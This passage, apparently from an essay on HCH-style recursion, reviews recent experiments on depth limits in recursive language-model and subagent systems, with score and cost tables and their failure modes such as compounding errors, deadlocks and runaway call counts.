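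Ought designed its experiments for people who each see one small part of a problem for 15 minutes, with a limit on the number of calls so that the recursion ends. Real replies take time to arrive, so Ought preferred to pause the clock at each subquestion and give the task to a new worker when the reply came. Anything the first worker hadn't written down is then lost. Several people therefore fill one position in the tree, whereas in HCH the same person fills it throughout. Ought's overview contains no scores, so it can't show whether people do better with more levels. It warns that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls, and suggests letting later workers revise earlier answers.

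### Recursive language models

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and they often do worse on long texts well before that limit. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put the text in a Python session instead of showing it to the model directly. The model writes code to inspect the text, and the code can call other models on parts of it.

With a depth limit of 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. With a limit of 1, it can call plain models, which have no Python session. With a higher limit, a call can start another full session. A call that would exceed the limit becomes a call to a plain model. The plain model serves as the base table, and a limit of n corresponds roughly to applying the consultation map n times.

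Zhang and colleagues tested limits from 0 to 3 on four tasks:

- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of code.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents to search.
- OOLONG has 50 questions that require labelling and counting nearly every line of a long list.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions that require comparing nearly every pair of lines.

The table gives the score out of 100 and the average cost per question.

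| Model and task | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
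| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 ($0.82) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 68.7 ($1.10) |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 ($0.32) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 32.0 ($0.80) |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 ($1.77) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 19.0 ($1.61) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

For GPT-5, the second and third levels clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, where they added 18 points for six cents. On BrowseComp-Plus, the second level gained it only one question out of 150. For Qwen3-Coder, the second level added 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus but lowered its score on OOLONG by 22. Zhang and colleagues blame the losses on mistakes in Qwen3-Coder's code, since a model that often writes broken code will also do so in every nested session. This is the problem of accumulating errors, and the experiments used no voting to correct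 them.

The GPT-5 system also departs from HCH by using a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, for everything below the top level, so adding a level adds more of the weaker model's work. Qwen3-Coder called itself instead of a weaker model.

Costs didn't multiply with each level, because the limit allows nesting without requiring it, but they varied widely between runs. With a limit of 2, GPT-5's runs on OOLONG cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. With a limit of 1, the median run was cheaper than giving plain GPT-5 the whole text, but a few very long runs made the average higher. Similarly, a few enormous trees can dominate the mean size of random trees.

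### A replication with two other models

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on OOLONG and S-NIAH, a simple test of whether a model can find one fact hidden in a long text. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions.

| Model and task | Plain model | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100 | 85 | 70 |
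| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

The second level of recursion never helped. Wang considers the effects large enough to trust without repeated runs, but DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is also misleading, because the plain model had found the answers but explained them at length where the scoring program expected a fixed format. The gain may come more from formatting than from consulting copies.

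The extra time that recursion took is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question on its own, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two. In one two-level run, it was supposed to search a text for "magic numbers" but ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

### Spreading the same agents over more levels

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools, and a *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the depth limit for a system built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With at most four agents per task, the scores and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that the agents read were as follows.

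| Task | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 55.2 (2.75 billion tokens) | 54.9 (3.10 billion) | 52.2 (2.99 billion) |
| Everyday office and research tasks | 71.8 (185 million tokens) | 66.4 (261 million) | 63.2 (272 million) |

With up to six agents, three levels again scored worse than one on both tasks. But the cap on agents includes the top one, so a higher depth limit doesn't add agents and only lets the same ones work in a chain instead of side by side. In HCH, each new level adds people. The result is therefore better evidence about how to allocate a fixed number of calls than about whether a bigger tree gives better answers.

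Even one level of subagents didn't always improve scores. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored 76.7, Yuan and colleagues' system scored 75.5, and three other multi-agent systems scored between 67 and 72. Yuan and colleagues found that later steps in these tasks tend to depend on many earlier ones, so the work is hard to split into separate parts. cousin_it raised a similar concern in doubting whether people with one day each could rediscover general relativity.

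### Deeper trees on tasks that suit them

Most of these models were not trained in when to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act at every level of the tree. Each copy received a reward for completing its own subtask and, in some experiments, a bonus if the copies it started also succeeded.

One test was a crafting game in which the agent may have to make an item's ingredients from other ingredients. The training items needed four to six layers of crafting, with a depth limit of 6. The hardest test items needed seven to nine layers, with a limit of 12. The trained agents handled much harder items than those they had trained on, delegating up to ten levels deep. When subtasks could run in parallel, these agents finished up to 2.5 times faster than agents working alone.

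The game suits recursion, as chess with a move counter does, because an agent that delegates one layer of ingredients at a time will reach the basic ingredients before it reaches the depth limit. The design is also closer to HCH than one that puts a weaker model at the lower levels, because it uses the same model at every level. However, training changed the model that stands in for the person, so the consultation map kept changing too. The main comparisons are with agents that don't delegate, so it is hard to tell how much each extra level contributed.

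Extra levels can also reduce how much each agent has to read. *Spine* (2026) describes software that removes the details of a coding agent's finished subtasks from its working text and keeps only the results. Limiting the agent to one level of subtasks raised the average input per request from 59,800–78,100 tokens to 82,800–99,500 tokens on three coding tasks, because too much intermediate work stayed in its working text.

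### Repeated calls and deadlocks

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many questions one copy can ask. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with a limit of 1, Qwen3-Coder sometimes made a separate call for every line of a list, resulting in thousands of calls for one simple question. GPT-5 made about ten. The researchers had already changed Qwen3-Coder's instructions to include a warning about the cost of calls.

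In another run, Qwen3-Coder worked out an answer and stored it, repeated the whole process five times, then returned a different answer, which was wrong. Wang saw DeepSeek spend more than 12 minutes on one OOLONG question, writing out and rechecking work it had already done. In these cases a single copy kept working rather than starting a loop of questions, and HCH's time allowance would stop it.

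Agents that exchange results can get stuck in a different way. Yuan and colleagues describe a task in which one agent had to build a program and another had to test it on a simulated computer. The builder never received the computer's memory layout. It kept changing unrelated settings, while the tester kept requesting new builds and waiting for one that worked. Copies on separate branches of weak HCH can't deadlock like this, though the malaria questions depend on each other in a similar way.

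Zhang and colleagues gave one system explicit instructions for handling problems whose parts depend on one another in a circle. The system had to guess one answer, work out the rest from it and check whether they were all consistent. If they weren't, another model call would propose a new guess. This is a search for a fixed point with a separate check on the result. The full set of instructions, which also covered how to split up problems and verify answers, raised the score on a set of long reasoning problems from 50.6 to 65.6. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the method for circular problems, and the experiment used only one level.

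### How deep agents go when they choose for themselves

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, an agent defined in terms of itself, as HCH is. DOLORES splits a task into parts and gives each one to ordinary code, a plain language model or another DOLORES. The study recorded how deep the recursion went but didn't compare different depth limits.

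Across 14,148 runs with three models, the deepest level averaged 2.9. Only 12 runs went beyond ten levels, and every run ended, so the true rate of endless runs on similar tasks is probably below about 0.02%. This is good evidence that such trees usually end on the kinds of question tested, but it can't rule out a rare question that starts an endless chain. The paper recommends setting a maximum depth, such as ten levels, before using the agent in practice.

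The same study tested whether rival systems could catch up with DOLORES by voting. Each rival answered every question between 3 and 10 times, to match DOLORES's token use, and the majority answer counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, voting changed the rivals' scores by between −0.019 and +0.024, and DOLORES stayed ahead on all four sets of questions. The paper's explanation is that separate runs tend to fail in similar ways. The earlier majority model assumed independent errors, so it would overestimate the benefit of voting among copies like these.

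### Depth limits in agent software

Designers of these systems tend to choose low limits as a precaution. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), subagents can start their own subagents, with a default limit of 3 that users can change. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three levels (a parent, its children and its grandchildren). Gandhi and colleagues call the same height a limit of 2, because they count the top agent as level 0. Yuan and colleagues normally allow one level of subagents and four agents in total, to keep the number of agents from growing out of control.

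*AgentSpawn* also proposes a 30-minute timeout for each subagent. This stops a copy that would never finish, which a depth limit can't do. However, a parent that learns about the timeout may give an answer that depends on the time limit, the same problem as with the "no reply yet" message. *AgentSpawn* warns that the overhead of coordination may outweigh its benefits beyond three levels, and leaves open how to adapt the depth limit to the task.

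All of these limits are fixed, so none of these systems can show the extra power that Yang and colleagues proved for recursion whose depth grows with the problem.
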